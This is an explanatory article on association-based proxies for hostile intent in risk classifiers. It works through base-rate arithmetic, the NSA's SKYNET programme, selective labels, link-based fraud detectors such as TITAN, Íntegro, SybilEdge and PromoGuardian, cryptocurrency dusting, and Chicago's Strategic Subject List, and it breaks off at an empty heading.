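# Association-based proxies for hostile intent in AI risk classifiers

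## What an association-based proxy is and how its errors are counted

An association-based proxy is a feature that is not itself a hostile act but stands in for hostile intent because it tends to accompany known threats. Banks, police forces, social media companies and AI developers build such features into risk classifiers, programs that score people, accounts or AI agents by how likely they are to do harm. Suppose an online shop bans an account for fraud. A week later somebody opens a new account on the same phone, and the shop's software flags the account before it has been used to buy anything. The shop has observed only that the two accounts share a phone, and has inferred from this that the new account's owner intends fraud. The owner may well be the person who was banned, but may also have bought the phone second-hand, and the shop's records look the same either way.

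The banned account here is a seed, a person or account already labelled as a threat, from which a system computes how suspicious others are. The shared phone is a proximity feature, which is based on closeness to something in a network (as here), in space or in time. A co-occurrence feature is based on things appearing together, such as a particular word in a message or two people in one arrest record. Some systems use only direct links, while others pass suspicion from neighbour to neighbour through a whole network, which is called label propagation.

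Designers have good reasons to work this way. Nobody can observe intent, and by the time a fraudster acts the money has gone. Links are easy to record, and avoiding them costs attackers money. *Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks for Malicious Account Detection* (2020) builds a detector on such links. Attackers pay for their equipment, so their accounts share a small number of devices, and they work to short deadlines, so those accounts tend to act in bursts. *Connecting The Dots To Combat Collective Fraud* (2021) groups accounts that use the same IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) within a short time, and treats the size of the group as a warning sign. A fraudster can escape by buying a new address for every account, but doing so reduces the profit.

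*Connecting The Dots* treats it as very unlikely that innocent people will share an IP address, except on holidays like Thanksgiving, when neighbours may visit the same shopping site on the same day. *Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks*, by contrast, calls it quite common for normal accounts to share an address with malicious ones. Recent measurements favour the second view. *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses* (Hsu, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) used data from a large content delivery network and found that over 40% of traffic comes from less than 2% of active addresses. Some internet providers put hundreds or thousands of customers behind a single address, so if one of them is a fraudster, all the others are linked to that fraudster.

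### Base rates, false positives and precision

Evaluating a classifier involves four quantities. The base rate is the share of the whole population that really is a threat. Recall is the share of real threats that the system flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, and precision is the share of flagged cases that really are threats. A user who has lost an account cares about precision, but vendors and engineers more often quote recall and the false positive rate. A system can score very well on both while nearly all its flags are wrong.

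Take a platform with 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 are hostile. Its classifier has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,089 flags, 90 are correct, so precision is 0.9%. The system sorts 99.0% of all accounts correctly, but this overall accuracy does not reveal the problem, because a program that never flagged anyone would reach 99.99%.

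Overlooking the base rate in this way is called the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) introduced it to computer security with a medical example. If a test is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease, then someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of having it.

Bayes' rule, the theorem for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the reason easy to see when one writes it in odds:

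odds of hostility given the link = odds of hostility before × (share of hostile accounts with the link ÷ share of harmless accounts with the link)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much information the link carries. Suppose half of all hostile accounts share a device with a banned account, but only 0.5% of harmless accounts do. The link is then 100 times more common among hostile accounts, which makes it a strong signal by ordinary standards. But the odds that an account is hostile were 1 to 9,999 before considering the link, so the link raises them only to 100 to 9,999, or about 1 to 100. Among one million accounts, 50 hostile accounts and about 5,000 harmless ones would have the link, so roughly 99% of the linked accounts are harmless.

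A second signal of the same strength would multiply the odds by 100 again and bring them to about even, if it is independent of the first. But a family that shares a tablet will usually also share an IP address and a postal address, so a system that treats these as three separate grounds for suspicion counts the same household three times. *Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks* combines device sharing with bursts of activity, which is more promising because a family on one tablet has no particular reason to act in bursts.

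Lowering the false positive rate helps much more than raising recall. Axelsson imagined a small computer installation that produces a million log records a day, of which about 20 come from intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of one in 100,000 for 66% of its alarms to be real. If recall drops to 70% at that false positive rate, the share of real alarms falls only to 58%. If instead recall stays at 100% and the false positive rate rises to one in 1,000, the share falls to about 2%. Axelsson also cited studies of power stations and paper mills suggesting that most operators lose faith in a device well before half its alarms are false, though nobody had yet run the experiment in computer security.

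### SKYNET

The same arithmetic applied to SKYNET, a US National Security Agency programme that scored mobile phone users in Pakistan by their travel and calling patterns to find couriers for Al Qaeda's leaders. It became public through documents that Edward Snowden leaked and The Intercept (2015) published. One slide deck, *SKYNET: Applying Advanced Cloud-based Behavior Analytics*, lists the features analysts looked for, none of which is a hostile act: travelling from Peshawar to Lahore and back, swapping handsets often, taking only incoming calls, or being "one or two hops from other suspects" in the call network.

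*SKYNET: Courier Detection via Machine Learning*, a deck from June 2012, gives the error rates. The analysts trained a random forest (an algorithm that averages the votes of many decision trees) on six of seven known couriers and 100,000 random phones, then tested whether it could find the seventh. They repeated this for each courier. With the threshold set so that the system missed half the couriers, it wrongly flagged 0.18% of the random phones. The analysts then added training examples from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier", and the false positive rate fell to 0.008%.

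Those rates are very low, but the analysts went on to scan about 55 million phones. At 0.18%, that scan flags 99,000 innocent users, and at 0.008% it flags 4,400. For even half of the flags to be right at the lower rate, the system would also have to catch 4,400 couriers. Because it misses half of them, Pakistan would have to have 8,800 couriers. If there were 500, about 5% of the flags would be right.

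The error rates are unreliable. For *The NSA's SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people*, Grothoff and Porup (2016) asked Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, about the slides. Ball called the assessment "ridiculously optimistic" if the agency had tested the model on the records it trained on. The analysts avoided this for the couriers, at least, by holding each one out in turn. But there were only seven couriers, so missing one more or one fewer changes the miss rate by 14 percentage points. The seven also came from a known cluster, so six of them are probably an unusually good guide to the seventh. Ball expected the model to miss any terrorist who did not resemble the ones it had learned from.

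In the best-known result, the highest-scoring phone that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, whom the slide labels a member of Al Qaeda. Zaidan "absolutely" denied being a member when The Intercept asked him. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden and received his taped messages for broadcast, so his phone did move like the phone of someone in contact with the organisation. The model had detected a real link, but Zaidan's membership was an inference. The agency seems to have drawn that inference earlier, because he already had a number on a terrorist watch list.

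What happened to people with high scores is disputed. Grothoff and Porup suggested that the scores fed a kill list for drone strikes, and they put the number of people at risk at 15,000 even at the lower error rate. That figure is too high, because they multiplied the rate by Pakistan's whole population rather than by the number of phones the agency scanned. They also conceded that nobody outside the agency knew what followed a high score. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* says that SKYNET is unlikely to have selected targets alone, and that its output was more likely one of several sources for analysts and commanders. The behaviour analytics deck supports this reading, because it describes a "human in the loop" who evaluates and prioritises the travel reports. However, Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA, said in 2014 that "we kill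 people based on metadata." The documents establish that the agency scored people on thin evidence, but not that anybody died because of a score.

The laws of war let a state attack a civilian only for taking a direct part in hostilities, which is a test of conduct. Just Security warns that heavy use of metadata could, in practice, replace that test with one of membership or social association, even if a human makes every decision.

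George Danezis, a security researcher at University College London, gave Grothoff and Porup a fair reply to the alarming totals: an agency need not apply its classifier to everybody. If it looks only at people within two hops of known suspects, the base rate goes up and a smaller share of the people it flags are innocent. If one phone in 100 in that group belonged to a courier, the precision of the version with a 0.18% false positive rate would rise to about 74%. But this assumes that the false positive rate stays the same. It would probably rise, because a courier's innocent cousins and customers travel and call more like a courier than a random Pakistani does. The analysts had met a milder form of this problem when an early, simpler detector did "much worse" once they compared the couriers only with phones that had never left Afghanistan and Pakistan.

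### Selective labels

Calculating any of these rates requires knowing which cases were really hostile, but an organisation usually learns this only for the cases it chose to check. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem*. In their example, a court learns whether a defendant will return for trial only if the judge releases the defendant on bail. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering the problem as a graduate student consulting for a company that made very small loans. Repayment records showed who was right when loan officers had made a loan the model would have refused, but no such records existed when the officers had refused a loan the model would have made. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists studies of the same problem in policing, financial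 auditing and social media moderation.

If staff at the platform with a million accounts investigate only what the classifier flags, they will find 90 hostile accounts and never learn of the other ten, so recall in their records will be 100%. If they ban flagged accounts without investigating, they also won't learn which ones were innocent, because they can't observe how a banned account would have behaved. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) makes this point about bail, where nobody can observe whether a person detained by a judge would have missed court or committed another crime. If the platform also records every ban as a confirmed case of abuse, its recorded precision will be 100% too, even though 99 out of 100 flags are wrong.

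The damage can carry over into the next version of the model. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes the sequence for decisions such as loans. An organisation publishes a model, scores each case, and sees the outcome only where the score reaches the threshold. The threshold therefore determines which cases the next model can learn from, which can start a feedback loop.

Staff could check a random sample of the unflagged accounts, but when hostile accounts are rare, they would have to check a great many to find any. Only ten of the 989,911 unflagged accounts are hostile, so a random sample of 10,000 would have about a one-in-ten chance of including even one. D'Amour, commenting on work by Ben-Michael and colleagues, describes a partial solution. An organisation can randomly assign cases to two procedures already in use, such as human decisions with and without AI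 advice, and measure the difference in their errors. If a system is not yet in use, the data give only upper and lower bounds on that difference. The gap between the bounds grows with the share of cases that the old system stopped but the new one would let through.

Even complete records mislead when they measure the wrong thing. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) examines whether a model that predicts crime should use a person's neighbourhood. Such models learn to predict arrests, because police and courts have records of arrests rather than crimes. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives where police patrol heavily. That person has probably offended less, because it takes fewer offences to build up an arrest record there. If neighbourhood itself has little to do with crime, that person is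 also less likely to offend in future, yet more likely to be arrested again. Adding neighbourhood to the model therefore improves its predictions of arrests but worsens its predictions of crimes. The paper proves that, in a simple enough model, this happens whenever a feature, after accounting for the other features, is associated with the recorded outcome in one direction and the true outcome in the other. It also illustrates the effect with 25,918 felony arrests from a large US county, using simulated offending because the true offending is unknown. An engineer who tests the two models against arrest records will choose the one that is worse at predicting crime.

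### Ordering checks and imposing penalties

A weak signal can still be useful. Suppose the platform's reviewers can examine 1,000 accounts a day. They would find one hostile account every ten days if they picked accounts at random, but about nine a day if they picked from the flagged list. The classifier helps them find nearly 90 times as many hostile accounts, even though more than 99% of its flags are wrong.

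If the platform skips the review and suspends every flagged account, it shuts out 111 innocent users for each hostile one. The score is as accurate as before, but its mistakes now harm users instead of only taking up reviewers' time. To make suspension worthwhile, catching one hostile account must justify 111 wrongful suspensions, rather than about 112 examinations. That might be true of a bomb plot, but it is hardly ever true of spam.

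SKYNET looks much better as a way of ranking phones. Of its 500 highest-scoring phones, 21 were already under surveillance for other reasons, compared with an expected 0.64 in a random draw. Of the top 100, six were under surveillance, compared with an expected 0.13. The analysts took this as a sign that they were on the right track, and it is evidence that the features carried information. It is also a case of selective labels, because the agency was measuring agreement with its own earlier suspicions and nobody had established what the other 479 people were. Some of the overlap may also be circular, since a phone that appears in an intelligence report about couriers, and so in the training data, is the sort of phone the agency would already be watching. Still, calling patterns can help find people, and The Intercept's report acknowledges that the CIA used them to track the courier who led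 it to bin Laden.

Using a score to decide whom to check is defensible only if the reviewer has evidence that the score did not already include and is willing to change the conclusion because of it. On the slide that labels Zaidan a member of Al Qaeda, the analysts also wrote that he works for Al Jazeera. Being checked can also harm a person, especially when the check is secret surveillance.

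## Fake-account and fraud-ring detection: scoring accounts by their links

The online shop that flagged a new account for using a banned customer's phone checked only for a direct link to a known fraudster. Social networks, marketplaces and security companies also look for indirect links, across networks of millions of accounts, because fraudsters often work in groups and spread their activity widely.

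In *Graph-based Anomaly Detection and Description*, Akoglu, Tong and Koutra (2014) explain why scoring accounts by their links can work. Links are harder to disguise than behaviour. A fraudster can fake a login time or a location, but cannot see the whole network and so has trouble blending into it. Some fraud also spreads by word of mouth, so a fraudster's acquaintances are more likely than other people to commit it, and some needs a group that cooperates closely. Both produce homophily, the tendency of similar people or accounts to be linked. Link-based detection depends on homophily, so fraudsters have an interest in breaking it.

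### How a score passes along links

The simplest method is label propagation. It needs a graph, which is a set of accounts and the links between them. The designer decides what counts as a link, such as a shared device or a friendship, and gives each link a weight. The designer also gives the seeds, the known fraudsters, a fixed score of 1, and accounts that somebody has verified as honest a fixed score of 0. Everybody else starts at a neutral 0.5. The program then replaces each unlabelled account's score with the weighted average of its neighbours' scores, and repeats this until the scores stop changing. With s for a score and w for the weight of a link, the update for account i is

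new sᵢ = (wᵢ₁s₁ + wᵢ₂s₂ + …) ÷ (wᵢ₁ + wᵢ₂ + …)

where both sums run over i's neighbours.

In this example, a shopping site has banned two flatmates, Ravi and Tom, for fraud and given each a score of 1. Mia rents the third room in their flat, uses the same wifi and has done nothing wrong. She shares a payment card with her sister Nora, and Nora shares a delivery address with their mother Ruth, whom the site has verified as honest and scored 0. Mia and Nora start at 0.5. All links weigh the same, and the site flags anyone above 0.7. In the first round Mia's score becomes (1 + 1 + 0.5) ÷ 3 = 0.83 and Nora's becomes (0.5 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.25. The later rounds go as follows.

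| Round | Mia | Nora |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| Stable | 0.80 | 0.40 |

The site flags Mia, although nothing she did entered the calculation. Nora has a score of 0.40 without ever having met a fraudster.

Small changes to the graph would have cleared Mia. If the site had also recorded a link between her and her mother, her score would have settled at 0.57, so an innocent customer's score depends on how many of their honest acquaintances the site knows about. If the designer had given shared wifi a quarter of the weight of a shared card, she would have scored 0.50. The calculation also counts her links to Ravi and Tom as two pieces of evidence, although both reflect the single fact that she lives in that flat. Counting the flat once would have lowered her score to 0.67. But entering a spotless purchase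 history as a lower starting score would have made no difference, because the calculation ends at 0.80 whatever her starting score.

### From counter-terrorism to a general method

Phone companies were already using a one-step version of this in the 1990s, when they gave an account a high score for calling the same numbers as known fraudulent accounts. In 2005, researchers with US Air Force funding extended the idea to ranking people by how likely they were to be terrorists. Links between people were communications, meetings and presence in the same place at the same time, weighted by how often the two people had interacted. Known terrorists had a fixed score of 1, and everyone else started at 0.01. After scoring everyone, the program gathered more data on the 50 most suspicious people it had not yet looked into, then scored everyone again.

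The researchers tested the system on eleven simulated populations. In the three where every seed was a terrorist, the 100 people with the highest final scores were all terrorists. In four others, between 65% and 77% of the seeds were innocent, and the top 100 contained between one and 18 terrorists. The method is therefore informative when the seeds are accurate, but can do worse than guessing when most of them are innocent. These populations were also easy, since between 11% and 48% of the people in them were terrorists. When the researchers added information about the individuals themselves, even a nearly perfect profile of each person improved the ranking in only three populations, because the scores spreading from the seeds outweighed it, as they would have outweighed Mia's purchase history.

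The repeated averaging above is a convenient way to solve two equations: three times Mia's score equals two plus Nora's, and twice Nora's score equals Mia's. With millions of accounts, solving the equations directly means inverting a very large matrix. *Unifying Guilt-by-Association Approaches* (Koutra, Ke and colleagues, 2011) proves that three popular methods, developed separately, all lead to a similar matrix problem. The first is semi-supervised learning, the family that includes label propagation. The second, random walk with restarts, measures how often a walker who follows links at random, and sometimes jumps back to the start, visits each account. The third, belief propagation, passes estimates between neighbouring accounts of how likely each is to be a fraudster. The paper also introduces a version of belief propagation that runs twice as fast, is at least as accurate and always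 settles on an answer. If the methods are so similar, the choice between them probably matters less than the choice of links and seeds.

They introduce the subject with a man called Smith, several of whose friends have committed petty thefts. They write that most people would not be surprised if Smith turned out to be a hardened criminal. Even if that is true, petty theft by his friends is poor evidence of serious crime by Smith. Koutra and colleagues describe guilt by association as a way to combine weak signals into stronger ones, which again requires the signals to be independent.

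### Microsoft's TITAN

Microsoft uses label propagation on a very large scale in TITAN, a system that scores the files, internet addresses, emails and devices that appear in security alerts. Freitas and Gharib (2024), in *Web Scale Graph Mining for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, describe a layered graph that links each organisation to its security incidents, each incident to its alerts, and each alert to the items involved in it. If a known malicious file and an unknown internet address appear in the same alert, the address becomes more suspicious. On average, 3% of these items start as malicious, 58% as benign and 39% as unknown. TITAN fixes any score of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1 and repeatedly averages the rest until they settle, after about 20 rounds.

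Links also expire. In the settings that Freitas and Gharib published, a link between an alert and an internet address fades to nothing within 12 hours, while a link to a file lasts a week. This is sensible because an address may soon belong to somebody else, whereas a file's contents don't change. A looser link, at half weight, connects each address to its block of 256 neighbouring addresses, so some suspicion can reach a computer just because its address is in the same block as an attacker's.

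TITAN averaged an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.89 across 12 regions. Microsoft's security platform uses the results to interrupt attacks automatically, such as by disabling a user's account. According to customers and Microsoft's investigators, 99% of these interruptions were correct. The platform also interrupted 21% more incidents than before, almost twice as fast. This is strong evidence that association can carry information about threats, though the 99% covers only the interruptions, not the millions of things TITAN rates as high-risk every week.

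Freitas and Gharib chose label propagation partly because it ran more than five times as fast as belief propagation. They acknowledge that graph neural networks, which learn from data how to combine information from neighbouring accounts, are exceptionally good at this kind of classification, but Microsoft's existing computing setup could not run them.

### When fraudsters befriend honest people

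Social networks often spread trust instead of suspicion. The Spanish social network Tuenti used one such system, SybilRank (a "sybil" is a fake account). It starts with accounts that staff know to be real and passes trust along friendships for a few steps. Fake accounts that have few friendships with real users receive little trust, so they rank at the bottom.

Fake accounts can befriend real users quite easily. Boshmaf, Logothetis and colleagues report in *Íntegro* (2015) that an attacker could buy connections to 1,000 users for $26 or less. They also found that 32.4% of 8,888 Facebook users who received a friend request from a fake account posing as a stranger accepted it. When accounts are scored by their links, each such friendship passes trust to the fake, so the fakes with the most friends, which can do the most damage, look the most honest.

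Their reply was to predict which real users are victims, meaning people who accept requests from fakes, and to let less trust flow through them. Attackers can change how their own accounts behave but have no control over their victims' accounts, so victims are harder to disguise. Íntegro estimates each user's probability of being a victim from details such as the number of friends and the time since the last profile update. It then sets the weight of each friendship to

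weight = the smaller of 1 and 2 × (1 − p)

where p is the higher of the two users' probabilities. A friendship with somebody who is 95% likely to be a victim gets a weight of 0.1, and one between two users below 50% keeps the full weight of 1.

Boshmaf and colleagues illustrate this with nine accounts, five real and four fake. One real user has befriended three of the fakes, and the new weights cut the combined strength of those three friendships from 3 to 0.3. After four steps, the other real users have rank values between 105 and 117, the user who befriended the fakes has 46, and the highest-ranked fake has 5. The program has to stop early because the fakes' rank values catch up after more than 50 steps.

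The victim predictions were mediocre. On Tuenti's data, a randomly chosen victim got a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-victim 76% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The predictions still improved the ranking a great deal. Tuenti's analysts checked samples from the rankings and found that 95% of Íntegro's 20,000 lowest-ranked accounts were fake, compared with 43% of SybilRank's. The links were also a far better guide than user reports, since only 5% of the accounts users had reported were fake.

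The method still penalizes honest people. The victim in the example ranks below every other real user because they were too trusting. Newcomers also look like fakes, because they haven't had time to make friends. Of the people who had joined Tuenti in the previous month, 93% had 46 friends or fewer, compared with an average of 254. Boshmaf and colleagues expected these users to be false positives and left them out of the ranking, which protected them but also left every new fake unranked for its first month.

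SybilEdge, which Facebook researchers built to close that gap, examines accounts that are less than a week old or have sent fewer than 50 friend requests. Breuer, Eilat and Weinsberg (2020), in *Friend or Faux*, observed that fakes and real users choose different people to befriend, and that some people are much better than others at spotting a fake. SybilEdge therefore ignores how many friends a newcomer has and looks at whom the newcomer asked and what each of them answered. For every request, it multiplies the odds that the newcomer is fake by two ratios:

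(share of fakes' requests that go to this person ÷ share of real users' requests that do) × (chance of this answer to a fake ÷ chance of this answer to a real user)

Suppose 5% of new accounts are fake, so the odds that a given one is fake are 1 to 19. A new account sends a friend request to someone who accepts 80% of requests from real users but only 10% from fakes, and that person refuses. A fake's request is also twice as likely as a real user's to go to this person. The choice of recipient therefore multiplies the odds by 2, and the refusal multiplies them by 0.9 ÷ 0.2 = 4.5. Together they raise the odds ninefold and the probability that the account is fake from 5% to 32%. A second refusal of the same kind raises it to 81%. If a person accepts everyone, the second ratio is 1, so their acceptance doesn't make a fake look more real.

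For newcomers who had sent more than 15 requests, SybilEdge scored a random fake higher than a random real user about 91% of the time (a measure called the AUC). This figure was 80% when Breuer and colleagues used only the answers to requests and ignored whom the newcomers had chosen to send them to. They also compared SybilEdge with three methods that depend on homophily, using the roughly one million Facebook users in one country. The best of the three reached 77% but did no better than chance for newcomers who had sent more than 45 requests, because the busiest fakes had befriended many people who accept everyone, a problem Boshmaf and colleagues had already described.

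SybilEdge multiplies the ratios as if each request were independent evidence, which Breuer and colleagues concede is not true in general. The AUC also ignores the base rate, so readers cannot tell from it how many flagged newcomers were real. The researchers found that many of the wrongly flagged users were real people who had sent a lot of unwanted requests, and concluded that such false positives can be desirable. Facebook may well want to slow those people down, but sending too many friend requests is a different offence from running a fake account, and counting these errors as successes would make the detector look better at finding fake accounts than it is.

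### Harmless shoppers in PromoGuardian

PromoGuardian uses a graph neural network to find people who abuse promotions on Meituan, a Chinese retail platform that has more than 470 million users and loses about $10 million a year to this abuse. Some organise friends or strangers to buy discounted milk, beer or cooking oil beyond the limit for one account, then resell it. Others are local dealers who recruit people to place orders so that the dealer can claim cashback. Every purchase is genuine, so the abuse is hard to detect from a single transaction.

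Li, Han and colleagues (2025), in *PromoGuardian*, link two users if they buy the same product on the same day and have something else in common, such as the shop, the promotion, the location or a group chat. In two weeks of data, 75% of the fraudsters' transactions involved more than two kinds of link, while 61% of normal users' transactions involved only one. A neural network suits this pattern well because it can learn from the data how much each kind of link counts, whereas in plain label propagation the designer fixes the weights. It can also treat a shared shop, promotion and chat group together as stronger evidence than any one of them alone. PromoGuardian's network selects as seeds the 1.2% of users whose pattern of links is most unusual. The system then flags everyone with a strong enough link to a seed, which is still guilt by association. When Li and colleagues removed this last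 step in a live trial, the system found a quarter fewer fraudsters and precision fell from 93% to 70%.

On the two-week data, PromoGuardian had a precision of 91% and a recall of 70%, while the rival with the best overall performance had a precision of 47%. The 91% combines two groups with very different results. The system was correct for 99.5% of the flagged users who already had a label, but for only about 72% of those who had none, based on a sample of the unlabelled users that Meituan's staff checked by hand. The labelled group was an easy test because Li and colleagues took some of its normal users from the regular customers of dealers with no record of fraud, who are the people least likely to have links to a fraudster.

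Li and colleagues examined the ten largest groups of wrongly flagged users. These users had bought cheap milk from their local shop during a sale, and fraudsters had been active in all ten of the shops involved, often at the same time. Of the wrongly flagged users, 92% had bought the popular goods that the fraudsters were after, and 79% had made fewer than five purchases.

The link-strength formula helps to explain this. PromoGuardian divides the number of times two users coincide by the number of times the more active of them appears, then discounts the result when there is little data. Li and colleagues want 80 coincidences out of 100 to count for more than 8 out of 10, but at their default setting the discount is negligible in both cases. The discount is also mild for the smallest numbers. Two strangers who each bought once, on the same day, get a link strength of 0.73, while two accomplices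 who coincided eight times out of ten get 0.80. An occasional shopper who happens to coincide with a fraudster once therefore looks much like an accomplice.

Before punishing anyone flagged by this score, Meituan applies separate rules based on how often each user bought and how much they spent, which the graph leaves out. These rules cleared nearly all of the roughly 8,400 wrongly flagged users but rated 479 as medium-risk, which Li and colleagues call acceptable for the platform. During the live trial, the system uncovered a ring of 319 users that had cost Meituan $1,023 in total, and Meituan banned the ring's medium-risk users for one month.

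The label "fraudster" also implies more intent than the evidence supports. Of the people PromoGuardian caught in the live trial, 76% were ordinary customers who also made normal purchases, and Li and colleagues say that participants are often an organiser's friends or relatives who do not know the platform's rules. Someone who orders two packs of beer as a favour to a cousin has taken part in the scheme, as the graph correctly shows, but the graph contains no information about whether they meant to cheat anyone.

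### Labels inherited from an earlier classifier

Every system described here needs a list of known offenders for training and testing, and that list often comes from an older system. At Meituan, the user service team identified 5,373 fraudsters through investigations in the second half of 2024. The two-week dataset, which covers only selected regions, contains about 96,000. At that rate, the team would have needed about nine years to identify that many, so most of the labels probably came from the other source, a classifier that scores each user on 239 purchase statistics. That classifier was trained on even older labels, and staff checked samples of its output by hand.

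Suppose an old classifier flagged 100 people as fraudsters, 20 of whom are innocent, and missed ten real fraudsters. An engineer tests two new systems against that list. One reproduces the list and scores 100% on both precision and recall. The other makes no mistakes. It flags the 80 real fraudsters on the list and the ten that the old classifier missed, and it clears the 20 innocent people. Its measured recall is 80%, because clearing the innocent people counts as missing fraudsters, and its measured precision is 89%, because the ten new discoveries count as false alarms. The engineer will choose the system that copies the list because it has the higher scores. Training on the list has the same effect, because it rewards a system for flagging people who resemble the 20 innocent people.

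In a graph, a wrong label on one account also changes the scores of the accounts linked to it. If the shopping site flags Mia and then records her as a confirmed fraudster, her score is fixed at 1 and Nora's rises from 0.40 to 0.50, even though the evidence against Nora has not changed.

Facebook's test of SybilEdge had this problem because Facebook's existing classifiers supplied the labels for both training and testing. The 91% therefore measures how well SybilEdge uses a newcomer's first few days to predict the label those classifiers will later assign. Such predictions are useful if the classifiers are accurate, and Breuer and colleagues describe the labels as high-confidence. They also found that SybilEdge's AUC stayed above 80% for users who had sent more than 20 requests, even when they flipped 30% of the training labels at random. Random errors tend to cancel out, but if an old classifier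 regularly mistakes, say, newly arrived migrants for fakes, a new system can learn that error as a pattern.

In Microsoft's test of TITAN, Freitas and Gharib took some of the correct answers from experts and customers, and others from trusted detectors and from a formula that counts how many alerts, security products and organisations have implicated a file or address. Where the formula supplied the answer, TITAN was marked correct for agreeing with earlier alerts.

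PromoGuardian's live precision of 93% has a similar basis, because Li and colleagues counted a flag as correct whenever Meituan's existing risk rules rated the user as risky. Their analysis of missed fraudsters also assumes that the old classifier was right. PromoGuardian did not flag some people whom the classifier had listed, and 85% of these cases involved groups of fewer than ten. Li and colleagues treat all of these people as fraudsters, which may be right, but some could be innocent.

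The best remedy in these studies is manual review. Li and colleagues had staff examine a sample of the unlabelled users, which exposed most of the false positives. The review also showed that PromoGuardian had found about 21,000 fraudsters who were not on the old list, so it was not just reproducing its predecessor's results. Human judgement is also imperfect. Akoglu and colleagues cite evidence that experienced radiologists contradict themselves 20% of the time when they see the same chest X-ray twice, and that people do no better than chance at recognising a fake review from its text alone.

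### Links that outsiders impose

Both people must agree to a friendship, but one person can create some other links alone. For example, anyone who knows a wallet's address can send cryptocurrency to it, and the owner cannot refuse the transfer.

In August 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency comes from. *The Anatomy of Address Poisoning on Ethereum* (Dau, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) explains that users of the Ethereum network pay a fixed sum, such as 0.1 or 1 ether, into a pool of identical deposits. Later they prove mathematically that one of the deposits is theirs, without revealing which, and can have the money sent to any wallet. Within days of the sanctions, somebody had used the service to send 0.1 ether each, worth less than $200, to the publicly known wallets of celebrities and business figures, including the television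 host Jimmy Fallon and Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Cryptocurrency users call such unsolicited payments "dusting".

Every recipient now had a direct link to a sanctioned service. Justin Sun, the founder of the cryptocurrency Tron, said the lending site Aave had blocked his wallet after one of these payments. The Treasury later explained that its rules technically applied to the recipients, but that it would not prioritize enforcing the reporting requirements against them.

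How much harm an imposed link does depends on the scoring method. With label propagation, one bad link would raise the average of a famous wallet with 1,000 harmless links to only about 0.001. A new wallet whose only other link was to an honest person would jump to 0.5. A rule that blocks any wallet with direct contact with Tornado Cash would cut off both. Such rules exist because this contact is informative. Dau and colleagues estimate that about $38 million from a single type of scam went into the service between November 2022 and May 2025.

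That scam, address poisoning, creates unwanted links on a far larger scale. The scammer sets up a wallet whose address looks like one the target has paid before, then adds a tiny or worthless transfer between the two wallets to the target's history, hoping the target will later copy the wrong address. Dau and colleagues found about 56 million of these transfers over the same period, which led to 4,209 mistaken payments worth about $166 million, including one of about $70 million. The scammers wanted money and were not trying to incriminate anyone, but they left millions of links between innocent people and criminals.

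SybilEdge's approach of weighing the links that a user chose to make might protect the targets of dusting, who chose nothing, but not if the system took the direction of a payment as a sign of choice. In about 88% of the poisoning transfers, the record shows the payment going from the target to the scammer, so such a system would wrongly count the targets as having sent money to criminals. Scammers can create these records with genuine tokens, which allow an outsider to record a transfer of zero from somebody else's wallet, or with counterfeit tokens whose contracts were written for the purpose. People who fell for the trick did send money to the scammers, and Dau and colleagues identified their payments separately, partly to avoid mistaking the victims for the scammers' funders. Each Ethereum transaction carries the digital signature of whoever started it, so an analyst who examines the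 transaction behind a link can usually establish that the target of a poisoning transfer did not make it, but the link alone does not show this.

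## Chicago's Strategic Subject List: risk scores from co-arrests

In 2013 the Chicago Police Department began scoring people by their links to murder victims. Its Strategic Subject List, which an early police directive called the "heat list", applied the reasoning of the fraud detectors to arrest records. Fraud detectors use known fraudsters as seeds, but Chicago's first model used murder victims and predicted that the people linked to them would also be murdered.

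### Two counts and a curve

Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology built this first model, version 1.0. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, explain that it had only two inputs. One was the number of first-degree links, which are people arrested with the subject who later became homicide victims. The other was the number of second-degree links, which are homicide victims who had earlier been arrested with one of the subject's co-arrestees. Suppose police arrest Andre with Ben and, on another occasion, Ben with Carl, and someone later kills Carl. Ben then has a first-degree link to a homicide victim, and Andre has a second-degree link even if he never met Carl.

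The model added up each person's links over the previous five years, gave recent ones more weight, and fitted a quadratic curve to the totals. Simplified to a single weighted count n, such a curve has the form

risk = a + b × n + c × n²

When c is positive, each additional link adds more risk than the last. If a is 0 and b and c are both 1, five links give a risk of 30 and ten links give 110. Very few people have many links, so there is little data to constrain the top of the curve. In early tests, the model estimated some people's risk of becoming a homicide victim within two years at thousands of times that of the general public. Saunders and colleagues attribute such numbers mostly to the curve-fitting. The model reported the highest scores only as "500+".

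The formula ignored what the arrests were for, how old the person was and whether they had ever hurt anybody. Each of the 22 police districts was supposed to receive its 20 highest scorers, plus everyone who scored 500 or more, but a central operations unit then revised the names using its own intelligence. The 426 people who went onto the list on 26 March 2013 were therefore not simply the highest scorers.

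### Likely victims as persons of interest

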